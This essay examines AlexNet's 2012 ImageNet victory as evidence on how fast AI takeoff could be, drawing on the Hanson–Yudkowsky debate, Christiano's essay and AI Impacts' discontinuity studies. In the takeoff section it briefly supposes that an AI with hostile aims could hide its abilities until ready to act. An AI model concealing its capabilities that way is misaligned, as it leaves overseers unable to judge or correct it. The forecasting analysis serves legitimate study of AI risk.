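# The 2012 deep learning breakthrough as evidence about the speed of AI takeoff

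## What happened in 2012, and what is the takeoff debate about?

In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, an image-recognition program. That autumn it won ImageNet, a yearly contest in labelling photographs, with an error rate about ten percentage points below the runner-up's. Within a few years, most AI researchers had moved to its methods, known as deep learning.

Writers on the future of AI use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The sudden-jump view, also called fast takeoff or foom, is that one project will abruptly gain decisive ability. The gradual-progress view, or slow takeoff, is that many projects will first produce weaker but already important systems. AlexNet interests both camps. It looks like a sudden jump because three people beat the rest of the field in a single step, but they used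 a type of network about twenty years old, which seems closer to slow accumulation.

### The contest

In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had just arrived at Princeton, set out to collect pictures of every kind of object people commonly encounter. Many colleagues doubted that the learning programs of the day could use so much data, according to the journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* (2024). Li first planned to have students label the pictures, but a calculation showed that this would take them more than 18 years. Workers on Amazon's online marketplace Mechanical Turk did it in two years, with three people checking each image. The collection, ImageNet, held 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. It drew little notice when it was released in 2009, so Li turned part of it into a contest, which first ran in 2010.

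*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' history of the contest, describes how it worked. Entrants trained a program on more than a million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, then ran it on new photographs whose labels the organisers had kept back. The program could name five categories for each photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which none of the five matched the label. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

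Allowing five guesses is reasonable because a photograph labelled "dog" may also show a ball and a sofa, and a program that names the ball first is not really wrong. The organisers also tried a measure that counted only the first guess, and another that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. Both ranked the entries in the same order as top-5 error did, so the choice of measure did not affect who won.

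### The winning program

A neural network consists of many simple mathematical functions arranged in layers. Each function takes a weighted average of its inputs and passes a result to the next layer. To train a network, a programmer runs it on many examples. After each batch, an algorithm works backwards from the last layer and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have brought the output closer to the right answer.

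A convolutional neural network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so once it has learned to detect a pattern in one corner, it can detect that pattern anywhere. Yann LeCun developed this type of network to read handwriting about twenty years before AlexNet, and by the mid-1990s banks were using it to process cheques.

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip designed to draw video game graphics. It has hundreds of small processors that work at the same time, while an ordinary processor takes one step after another. The arithmetic used to train a neural network splits easily into pieces that a GPU can run at the same time. In 2006, the chipmaker Nvidia began offering CUDA, software that let programmers use its GPUs for work other than graphics.

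The Toronto team consisted of Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. They entered the contest under the name SuperVision; the name "AlexNet" comes from Krizhevsky's first name. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million parameters, which are weights adjusted during training. Lee compares it with a network that LeCun described in 1998, which had seven layers and 60,000 parameters. AlexNet had eight layers and a thousand times as many parameters, but Lee judges that its architecture was otherwise similar. The team trained it on two Nvidia gaming cards, which was hundreds of times faster than using an ordinary processor. They also used a new trick called dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units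 during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any few of them.

The runner-up, a group at the University of Tokyo, computed features that researchers had designed by hand. It summarised them for each photograph as a long list of numbers and gave the list to a fairly simple classifier. AlexNet instead learned its features during training, starting from the raw red, green and blue values of the pixels.

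AlexNet had a top-5 error of 16.4%, almost ten points lower than the second-place Tokyo group's 26.2%. The other four teams had errors between 27.0% and 34.5%, which put third place less than a point behind Tokyo. The Toronto team also won a second competition, in which programs had to mark where the object was in the picture. Its error there was 34.2%, against 50.0% for a team from Oxford, although the organisers thought Toronto's method for locating objects was the weaker one.

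Many accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3% rather than 16.4%. Both numbers are correct, because the Toronto team submitted several entries. The 16.4% result used only the contest's own training photographs, while the 15.3% result also used photographs from the autumn 2011 release of the larger ImageNet collection. Russakovsky and colleagues list 16.4% in their table of results and put 15.3% in a note. The 16.4% figure is the better one to compare with Tokyo's 26.2%, since it leaves out the benefit of extra data. The choice makes little difference here, because AlexNet made 37% fewer errors than the runner-up at 16.4% and 42% fewer at 15.3%.

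The result surprised Li, who had set up the contest. Neural networks were out of fashion, and she had thought of them as "a dusty artifact encased in glass", according to her memoir, which Lee quotes. When Krizhevsky presented the work in Florence that October, LeCun stood up and called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". Russakovsky and colleagues also call 2012 a turning point. Measuring how far the result exceeded the earlier trend requires the scores from other years.

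### The debate about takeoff

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would far surpass everything else. The posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Yudkowsky's case rests on the distinction between a process of improvement and the things it improves. Cats, for example, evolved by natural selection but do not redesign it. Scientists build on one another's discoveries, but with much the same brains as the first farmers. There have been a few exceptions, such as sexual reproduction and writing, and Yudkowsky thinks everything went faster after each one. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be a far larger exception, because it could use each improvement to find the next. Yudkowsky concluded that past rates of economic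 growth are a poor guide to what such a system could do, and that the system might not need to cooperate with the rest of the world.

Hanson answered with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good for making better tools. It keeps its improvements secret until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. If a head start in tools that improve tools were enough, Engelbart's team should have pulled far ahead of everyone else. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thinks this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones come from a big community of builders and users.

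Hanson then listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor in a field gets ahead of the others. One is "lumpy design", the degree to which quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. Lumpier design widens the gap between first and second place, while information leaks narrow it because competitors copy the leader. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added to it. His most important addition was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this was why human brains had taken over the planet and Engelbart had not. The two accepted much the same causes but disagreed about which would matter most once the competitor was an AI.

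In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued for a gradual takeoff in his essay "Takeoff Speeds". Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) summarises the essay and the long argument with Yudkowsky that followed. Christiano turned the disagreement into a testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Christiano is therefore predicting a period of growth far outside modern experience before growth becomes fast enough to count as runaway.

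The argument for a slow takeoff is that anyone who can build an impressive machine could usually have built a somewhat worse but still very valuable one a little earlier. Similarly, before any AI is very good at improving AI, one that is mediocre at it will already have sped up progress. By Alexander's account, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

Yudkowsky has two kinds of objection. The first is to using world output to measure takeoff. Regulators can keep useful AI off the market for years, and an AI with hostile aims might hide its abilities until it was ready to act, so output could stay on its old path until very late. The second is about progress itself. Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees have brains rather like ours but almost no technology, which seems to imply that a modest change in design can hugely change what a mind can do. Christiano replies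 that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or engineering, so it left easy gains in those abilities untouched, whereas AI developers are trying to make useful systems and will find such gains as soon as they can. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales leap when it finally opens one, but few companies that care about profit would have left that gap.

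The speed of takeoff affects how people should prepare. If takeoff is gradual, governments and researchers will see it coming and can test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, though no single group will be in control. If it were sudden, they would have little warning, safety methods would have to work the first time, and whoever had the first such system would hold most of the power.

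### Discontinuous, fast and local

Yudkowsky's scenario combines three claims that people often argue about as though they were one. The first is that progress will be discontinuous, meaning that a single advance will be well above the earlier trend. The size of a discontinuity is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if an error rate has been falling by two points a year and then drops by ten at once, the drop equals five years of progress. The second claim is that progress will be fast in calendar time. The third is that it will be local, meaning that the gain will stay with the group that made it. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, treats speed and continuity as separate factors.

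Progress can be fast without being discontinuous. An online discussion titled *a slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with a small calculation. Suppose that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that its output triples every year. Four years before AI output equals human output, it adds only about 1% to what people produce. That figure then rises to 4%, 11%, 33% and 100%. Total output roughly doubles over those four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output takes it past the mark. In the following year AI output grows from 100% to 300% of the human level, so total output doubles in a single year. This world passes Christiano's test, and the growth rate of AI output never changes. Yet somebody who started paying attention when AI was adding a tenth of human output would have about two years before AI output equalled human output.

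Tom Davidson reached a similar position in *what a compute centric framework says about ai takeoff*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In Davidson's model, AI abilities rise continuously, without a jump, as algorithms improve and training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system) grows. Assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100, Davidson still gives about a 25% chance that AI will go from being able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work to all of it in under a year, and about a 50% chance that it will take less than three years. These are personal estimates and should be weighted accordingly, but they show that a person can reject the jump and still expect a very fast takeoff. Calling a continuous takeoff "slow" obscures this, a problem raised in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*.

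A discontinuity does not have to lead to rapid change either. Yudkowsky likes the example of the Wright brothers, who built the first aeroplane that could fly at all, not a slightly better version of one that almost worked. Even if this was a jump, regular passenger flights by aeroplane across the Atlantic did not begin until 1939, more than three decades later.

Hanson's position in 2008 shows that locality is independent of speed. He estimated that the next great innovation would lead to an economy that doubles every month, and this was the estimate Yudkowsky was disputing, although Alexander's summary makes Hanson sound like a believer in slow change over decades or centuries. Hanson thought the gains would spread through the whole economy because information now leaks so easily. Gradual progress can also be local. If a company secretly improves its product by 30% every year while its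 rivals manage 20%, after ten years its product is more than twice as good as theirs, even though there was no jump in any year.

The 2012 contest bears most directly on discontinuity, because the organisers scored entrants the same way for several years, so we can compare the gap with earlier gains. It also bears on locality. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces Hanson's later description of a local explosion, in which a small team with tiny resources by global standards finds one big innovation in AI architecture and quickly pulls ahead. AlexNet's team of three people with two gaming cards roughly fits the first part of that description, and the later contests show whether the rest fits. The case tells us much less about speed. AlexNet labelled photographs and could not work on the design of its successor, so its victory does not measure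 how long AI would take to go from human level to far beyond it. At most, we could find a lasting rise in the yearly rate of progress after 2012, in a field that was then still far from human-level ability.

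## How large was the jump compared with earlier progress?

The organisers had run only two contests before the one AlexNet entered. In 2010 a team from NEC Labs and two American universities had the lowest top-5 error, 28.2%. Xerox's European research centre won in 2011 with 25.8%, and AlexNet reached 16.4% in 2012. The lowest error fell by 2.4 percentage points in 2011 and by 9.4 in 2012.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* converts these numbers into years of earlier progress. AI Impacts is a research group that studies how advanced AI might arrive, and it has applied the same method to ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies.

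### The calculation

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* also subtracts the years the gain took. If a record had been rising by two units a year and then rises by 200 units over five years, the gain equals 100 years of progress, but the discontinuity is 95 years.

For AlexNet, the gain of 9.4 points is 3.9 times the previous year's 2.4. Subtracting the one year that had passed leaves 2.9 years.

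Percentage points may be a poor unit for this comparison, though, because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is probably much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation using the logarithm of the error rate, which counts every halving as the same amount of progress, and using one divided by the error rate, which is the average number of photographs a program labels per mistake. That number was 3.5 in 2010, 3.9 in 2011 and 6.1 in 2012.

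| Scale | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Ratio | Discontinuity in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Halvings of the error | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Photographs per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

These figures round to the 3, 4 and 6 years that AI Impacts published. The group reports a discontinuity only if it is at least ten years, and calls it large only if it is at least a hundred. AlexNet was a few years early, which is below the threshold for reporting.

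The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because no result could have reached ten years on that scale. Even a program that made no errors in 2012 would have gained only 25.8 points, which the same calculation converts to 9.8 years. Reaching ten years was possible on the other two scales. It would have taken an error rate of 9.7% on the logarithmic scale, or 13.3% on the scale of photographs per mistake. AlexNet's 15.3% entry, which used extra training photographs, comes to about 5 and 7 years on these two scales respectively.

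### How far the result can be trusted

The biggest weakness is that the earlier trend rests on only two data points, the minimum AI Impacts requires to measure a discontinuity. AI Impacts describes the shape of the curve before AlexNet as "entirely ambiguous" and assumes a straight line for simplicity.

The comparison divides AlexNet's improvement by a single yearly gain, the one between the 2010 and 2011 winners, so it is sensitive to small changes in the 2011 result. If the 2011 winner's error had been 27.0% instead of 25.8%, AlexNet's lead on the logarithmic scale would grow from 4 years to more than 10. If it had been 24.6%, the lead would shrink to 2 years. Only four teams entered in 2011, and the second-placed team's error was 31.0%, worse than the 2010 record. Without Xerox, the 2011 winner, the contest would have shown no earlier progress to compare AlexNet with.

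Uncertainty about the size of the jump comes mainly from which teams happened to enter and what they tried, and much less from which photographs were in the test set. The test set had 100,000 photographs, and Russakovsky and colleagues estimated from repeated random samples that AlexNet's error lay between 16.0% and 16.8%, with 99.9% confidence.

The test also changed. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, partly because some, such as "New Zealand beach", did not suit a contest that involved locating objects. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds, which are hard to tell apart. Russakovsky and colleagues still consider the years comparable because the number of categories and photographs stayed about the same.

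We can check this because Krizhevsky and colleagues also ran the Toronto network on the 2010 photographs, and they report a top-5 error of 17.0%. The best earlier results were 28.2%, from the 2010 contest, and 25.7%, from a method that Xerox researchers published in 2011. These three numbers give discontinuities of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.8 years on the three scales, slightly less than the contest results do. When only the first guess counts, the errors were 47.1% for the 2010 contest result, 45.7% for the Xerox method and 37.5% for the Toronto network, which give discontinuities of 4.9, 5.6 and 6.4 years. So neither the new categories nor the allowance of five guesses explains why the discontinuities are below ten years.

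The jump does exceed ten years of progress if AlexNet is compared with the older methods from the same year, rather than with the previous record, as AI Impacts does. The best of those methods, Tokyo's, had an error of 26.2%, only two points better than hand-designed features had achieved in 2010. At that rate, on the logarithmic scale, they would have needed about 13 more years to reach AlexNet's 16.4%. Part of this gap is probably due to the dog breeds. A single AlexNet network had an error of 17.0% on the 2010 photographs and 18.2% on the 2012 ones, which suggests that the later test was harder. Adjusting Tokyo's result by the same proportion reduces the figure to about 7 years. It seems safest to say that AlexNet was between a few years and a little over a decade ahead. The data are too thin to show whether the lead exceeded ten years, but nothing in them suggests that it was as long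 as a century.

### Other tests and longer records

Labelling photographs in one contest is a narrow skill, so it helps to check for the same jump on other tasks. The contest's other task, marking where an object is, began in 2011 with only two entries, and the better one had an error rate of 42.5%. AlexNet reduced this to 34.2%, a drop of about a fifth, compared with more than a third in labelling. There is no earlier trend to compare this drop with, because the task had been run only once before.

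The Toronto team also tested its method on a much larger set of ImageNet photographs, with 10,184 categories. Its top-5 error was 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best previously published result. That is about a third fewer errors, close to the improvement in the contest, so the advance was not limited to the contest's 1,000 categories.

PASCAL VOC, an earlier contest that started in 2005, would provide a longer record, but it had only 20 categories and about 20,000 photographs in 2010, so its scores cannot simply be joined to ImageNet's. They do show that the older methods were still improving. In 2010 Xerox researchers changed how their program summarised hand-designed features, and its average precision (a score for which higher is better) on the 2007 PASCAL photographs rose from 47.9% to 58.3%. Another group had already reached 63.5% in 2009, so this improved one method but did not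 set a record.

Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a short blog post built around a few plots, describes object detection accuracy as flat for years before 2012 and rising afterwards, with speech recognition following. If detection was flat, a longer series would make the jump look bigger, because the calculation divides by the earlier yearly gain, which would be close to zero. But the post gives no numbers in its text, so it doesn't establish how big the jump was.

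MNIST, the best-known test of reading handwritten digits, doesn't help either, but for the opposite reason. By 2012 programs already had an error rate below 0.3% on it, which Krizhevsky and colleagues describe as close to human performance, so even a much better method could have improved the result very little.

### A single jump or a faster rate?

Progress can depart from its earlier trend by jumping once and then continuing at the old rate, or by speeding up and staying faster. Both look the same in the first year, so telling them apart requires results from later years.

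From 2012 the organisers kept the categories and the test photographs fixed, which makes the later results easier to compare than the earlier ones. The winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes the Microsoft entry that won in 2015 with an error of 3.57%.

| Year | Best top-5 error | Fall in points | Share of errors removed | Halvings |
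|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 0.13 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% | 0.65 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% | 0.49 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% | 0.80 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% | 0.91 |

In percentage points, the 2012 gain was nearly twice that of any later year. On the logarithmic scale, which measures the share of remaining errors removed, the gains in 2014 and 2015 were both larger. The error rate halved an average of 0.73 times a year in the three years after AlexNet, slightly more than AlexNet's 0.65 and almost six times the 2011 rate.

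The logarithmic scale is the better guide because an error rate cannot go below zero, so drops measured in percentage points must eventually shrink, however good the programs become. By 2015 the error rate was already below 4%.

If AlexNet had been a single jump and the winning error had then gone back to falling by about 9% a year, it would have been about 12.6% in 2015, more than three times the actual 3.57%. At the old rate, without any deep learning, the error would have reached 3.57% around 2033. By 2015 the field was therefore about 18 years ahead of its old trend. Only about 4 of those years came from the 2012 result, and the rest came from later progress.

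Like the original calculation, this comparison has a weak point in its old rate, which comes from one pair of years. But only a large error in that rate would reverse the conclusion. Even if the old rate had been three times as high, at 0.38 halvings a year, the rate in every year from 2012 to 2015 would still have exceeded it.

The later gains also needed ideas that AlexNet did not contain. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected their results to improve if they simply waited for faster GPUs and bigger datasets, but the contest's training set stayed at about 1.28 million photographs after 2012. Faster hardware contributed an amount not estimated here, but some of the improvement clearly came from design, as with the 2015 winner.

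Kaiming He and colleagues had found that adding layers to a network could make it worse. In one comparison, a 34-layer network had a first-guess error of 28.5%, while a similar 18-layer network had 27.9%. The deeper network did worse even on the photographs it had trained on, so memorising those photographs could not explain its higher error. In principle, the extra layers could have passed their input along unchanged and done no harm, but training did not produce that solution.

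Their remedy was to add the input of each small group of layers back to the group's output. The group then has to learn only a correction to its input, and if no correction helps, training can push the group's weights towards zero. With these shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, and the team then trained networks of 152 layers. Their winning entry combined several networks.

Comparing programs with people gives another view of the pace. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a median error of 19% for five people who tried the task with no training. AlexNet, in 2012, was the first contest entry to beat that. The better of two people who had practised on hundreds of photographs had an error of 5.1%, and a single Microsoft network beat this in 2015 with 4.5%. Programs took at least 14 years to reach the untrained level, counting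 from an early network of 1998, and then three more to pass the trained level. The comparison is rough because it relies on five untrained people and one trained person, but the difference between 14 years and three is large.

AI Impacts also found that progress from 2015 to 2020 was slower than before. The faster rate therefore lasted at least three years after AlexNet, but it would be wrong to extrapolate it indefinitely. "Change of slope" still describes 2012 to 2015 better than "jump" does. This matters for the takeoff debate because people can argue from a lasting speed-up even when the first step was modest.

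### How rare are large jumps?

Whether a lead of a few years is remarkable depends on how other technologies progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty of these trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more. AI Impacts counted 88 discontinuities in total, 39 of them large.

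These counts overstate how common jumps are. The researchers collected about ninety suggested technologies that might have advanced abruptly, then chose among them based partly on how likely a jump seemed and partly on whether they could find data. They therefore treat the results as a loose upper limit on how often jumps happen in similar technologies. AlexNet was one of the suspected jumps, but it did not reach the threshold.

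Many of the 88 are also doubtful in the way AlexNet is. If a trend is short or noisy, a new point can easily fall far from a line fitted to the earlier points. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "robust" only when a researcher judges that it clearly broke from an established trend. Only ten events produced robust discontinuities of a hundred years or more, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons. AlexNet would probably not have counted as robust even with a much lower error, because there had been only two earlier contests.

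Nuclear weapons are an example of a very large jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that the power of explosives for a given weight had risen about fourfold in a thousand years, from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT, before reaching about 4,500 times that of TNT in 1945. AI Impacts estimates that this jump was equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. AlexNet, by comparison, labelled about 1.6 times as many photographs per mistake as the previous winner.

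Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because any advance looks enormous against a slow trend. Builders took seven thousand years to get from structures of 5 metres to ones of 13 metres, so the first great Egyptian pyramid, at 62.5 metres, was bound to be thousands of years ahead of the trend. Image recognition was already improving by about 9% a year, so it would have taken a much larger advance to put it a century ahead.

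The kind of measurement also matters. Of the 88 discontinuities, 73 were in product features, such as the size of a ship, which are often not the product's main purpose. Six trends measured something closer to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day. Those trends had two discontinuities in total, neither of them large. The ImageNet error seems closer to this second group, since lowering it was the entrants' goal.

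AI Impacts studied only one other AI trend, the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. That trend was so smooth that Grace singles out a point in 2008 that was four years ahead of it. AlexNet's lead on the logarithmic scale was about the same size. Grace acknowledges that two cases are too few to show that AI advances smoothly, but neither contains a jump of more than ten years by the group's method.

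AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, written before the survey was finished, called the base rate of large discontinuities "extremely low". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Grace later concluded that they were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. Large, robust discontinuities accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the trends studied, which were chosen because they were likely to contain jumps.

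Grace also noticed that jumps tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest temperature at which a material could conduct electricity without resistance had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new material brought a jump equal to 140 years of progress at that rate, and the temperature then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a jump is a reason to expect fast progress to follow. The years after AlexNet fit the pattern, even though AlexNet's jump was below the threshold for a discontinuity.

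Some of the largest jumps had steady progress behind them. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the quickest passenger liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they could not affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles. Someone who had followed the progress of aeroplanes, and not just the record, would have been much less surprised.

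## Could steady progress have produced a sudden win?

A record can fall suddenly even if every method improves steadily. For example, a field might have two methods for the same task. The established method's error rate starts at 28.2% and falls by 9% a year, while a neglected method's starts at 60% and falls by 35% a year. These numbers are invented, though they resemble the contest's.

| Year | Established method | Neglected method | Best result in the field |
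|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.2% | 60.0% | 28.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 39.0% | 25.7% |
| 3 | 23.4% | 25.4% | 23.4% |
| 4 | 21.3% | 16.5% | 16.5% |

In year four the best result falls by 6.9 points, after falls of 2.5 and 2.3 points in the two years before. Neither method improved unusually fast that year, but the neglected method overtook the established one. Anyone who had followed only the best result would not have seen it catching up. On the logarithmic scale, AI Impacts' calculation would give a discontinuity of 2.7 years, compared with 4.1 years for AlexNet.

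The best error rate also keeps falling faster after the jump, because it now comes from the method that improves faster. In the example, it would reach 10.7%, 7.0% and 4.5% over the next three years. The contest's winning error rates in the three years after AlexNet were 11.7%, 6.7% and 3.57%. The invented rates imitate the real ones, so this resemblance is not evidence that the example describes what happened. The example does show that a single mechanism can produce both a jump and lasting faster progress. Evidence that it did so in 2012 has to come from the years before, when neural networks were the neglected method.

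### What the example requires

If people test both methods every year, the lowest error can't fall by a larger percentage in a year than the faster-improving method's error does, because the previous year's record was at least as good as that method's result. The contest's lowest error fell by 36% in 2012, so neural networks must already have been improving by at least 36% a year. At exactly that rate, a network would have tied with Xerox in 2011. At 40% a year, the average rate after AlexNet, a network would have had an error of about 27% in 2011 and 45% in 2010. That is possible, but it means neural networks overtook the other method just after the 2011 contest.

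The timing matters less if people don't test the neglected method every year. Suppose nobody in the example runs it until year five, when its error would be 10.7%. The best result then drops from 21.3% to 10.7% in one year, more than either method ever improves in a year. A longer delay would make the drop larger, so how abrupt the win looks depends on how long people ignored the method as well as how fast it was improving.

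The winners in 2010 and 2011 did not use neural networks, so their scores do not show how well a network would have done. We can look instead at how much computing power went into machine learning in those years, and at how well networks did on other tests.

### Computing power before and after 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems built since 1952. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, growing by about half each year, which was close to the rate at which chips were improving. After that it doubled about every six months, more than quadrupling each year.

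The researchers saw a change of slope at the transition but no jump. The later rate was nearly the same whether they started the new period in 2010 or 2012. The earlier trend is much less certain than the later one because it rests on only 19 systems over nearly six decades. The estimates count only the final training run, not failed attempts. The researchers expect most of the estimates to be accurate to within a factor of two.

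Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. Krizhevsky and colleagues ran about 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs. Running one photograph through the network takes about 1.4 billion operations, and training on it takes about three times that. The trend that Sevilla and colleagues fitted from AlexNet onwards starts at 8 × 10¹⁶, so AlexNet used about six times as much compute as a typical notable system of its date. With compute doubling every 5.7 months, AlexNet was about 15 months ahead of the trend. This lead is modest, since individual systems vary widely around the trend.

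Researchers were training neural networks on graphics cards (GPUs) at least six years before AlexNet's victory in 2012. Sevilla and colleagues list work from 2005 on how useful GPUs could be for large-scale machine learning, and a convolutional network trained on a GPU in 2006 to process documents. In 2009 Rajat Raina and colleagues used GPUs to train a network with 100 million parameters, more than AlexNet's 60 million. Dan Cireşan and colleagues greatly improved on the best results for recognising handwritten digits in 2010 and 2011, using networks with up to nine hidden layers. Their convolutional networks also won a traffic sign recognition contest before AlexNet's victory, beating entries that used traditional methods.

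Speech recognition was moving in the same direction. A 2009 workshop co-organised by Hinton argued that the field would need deep networks to overcome its main difficulties. By 2012 four of the leading speech laboratories had said in a joint paper that they expected major advances from deep networks. For these reasons Sevilla and colleagues prefer to date the deep learning era from 2010.

So neural networks were improving before 2012, and specialists could see it. This supports part of the two-method example but does not provide yearly scores for the neglected method, because these networks worked on digits, road signs and speech, and nobody can combine those results with ImageNet's in a single series.

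### Does the jump shrink when resources are counted?

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson argued against putting a lot of effort into AI risk so early, largely because he expected that AI progress would not be very lumpy. In the online discussion, a reader asked whether the rapid fall in ImageNet errors was evidence against this. Hanson replied that, as he understood it, the fall looks much less out of line with the trend when scaled against the hardware and other resources that went into the task.

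By a rough calculation, the yearly rate of progress rose almost sixfold between 2010–2011 and 2012–2015, but progress per doubling of training compute rose by only about half. From 2010 to 2011, the contest's best error fell by 0.13 halvings. At the older rate of growth, compute doubled 0.56 times a year, which gives 0.23 halvings of the error per doubling of compute. From 2012 to 2015, the error halved 0.73 times a year while compute doubled 2.1 times a year, which gives 0.35 halvings per doubling.

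The answer depends on which compute trend applies to 2010 and 2011. If compute was already doubling every six months, the correction removes none of the speed-up. The older, slower trend seems fairer because the contest's early winners were not the kind of system that drove the faster growth, but neither trend describes contest entries specifically.

AlexNet showed that large networks worked, which gave people a reason to spend more on them. Some of the extra resources after 2012 were therefore a result of the breakthrough, so dividing by them hides part of its effect. The correction works better for the years before the contest, when the growth in compute cannot have been a response to AlexNet.

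Hanson also argued in his reply that any large field has some parts that move faster than the rest, so a fast-moving part is surprising only if it is unusually large. Image recognition was one part of AI, and people remember it because of the 2012 breakthrough.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) combines 8,858 task-dataset pairs into one index of progress across the whole field, much as a stock market index combines share prices. The index has doubled about every two and a half to three years. The number of AI papers and patents, for which records go back much further, has doubled about every ten years, and even the "AI winters", when funding fell sharply, do not stand out as exceptions.

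They explain this with a formula in which research output is proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.2, multiplied by the number of researchers raised to the power 0.8. They took the 0.2 from the share of research organisations' income that does not go to wages, rather than fitting it to the AI data. Doubling computing power raises output by only about 15%. Rapid, steady growth in hardware would produce slower but equally steady growth in AI research.

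This gives some support to Hanson's point about selection, but it is little evidence about whether any single advance was large, because counts of papers measure activity and averaging thousands of benchmarks would smooth out a jump in one of them. Douglas and Verstyuk also found that patents have grown much faster since 2012. They suggest that AI's share of all computing has risen, as Nvidia's revenue grew from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. So even these aggregate data show signs of a change in the growth rate around the time of AlexNet.

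### Why neural networks stayed neglected

If the networks were improving and GPUs were on sale, it is strange that so few people in computer vision were using them. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, offers an explanation that starts from a forecast the roboticist Hans Moravec made in 1998. Moravec expected supercomputers to become powerful enough for useful neural networks long before AI researchers could use them, because the owners would reserve the machines for more prestigious work such as physics simulations. He thought AI would have to wait until machines costing about $1,000 were powerful enough, and that these would reach the level of small animals in the 2010s.

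AlexNet's two graphics cards launched at about $500 each, and Gwern estimates that the whole computer cost about $1,500. This fits Moravec's forecast well, although his comparisons between computers and animal brains were very loose.

A lack of computing power had stopped people much earlier. Peter Norvig, who later co-wrote the standard AI textbook, was a student at Berkeley when Hinton gave a talk there around 1981. The talk inspired Norvig and some fellow students to build a neural network from scratch. It solved toy problems, but it ran on a real one for a night and another day without settling on an answer, and they went back to programs based on hand-written knowledge. Gwern estimates that a GPU from 2020 could do all the arithmetic in that attempt in under a thousandth of a second. Liu (2024) tells a similar story in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* about the AI pioneer Marvin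 Minsky, who abandoned neural networks after the 1950s because he couldn't afford one with several million artificial neurons.

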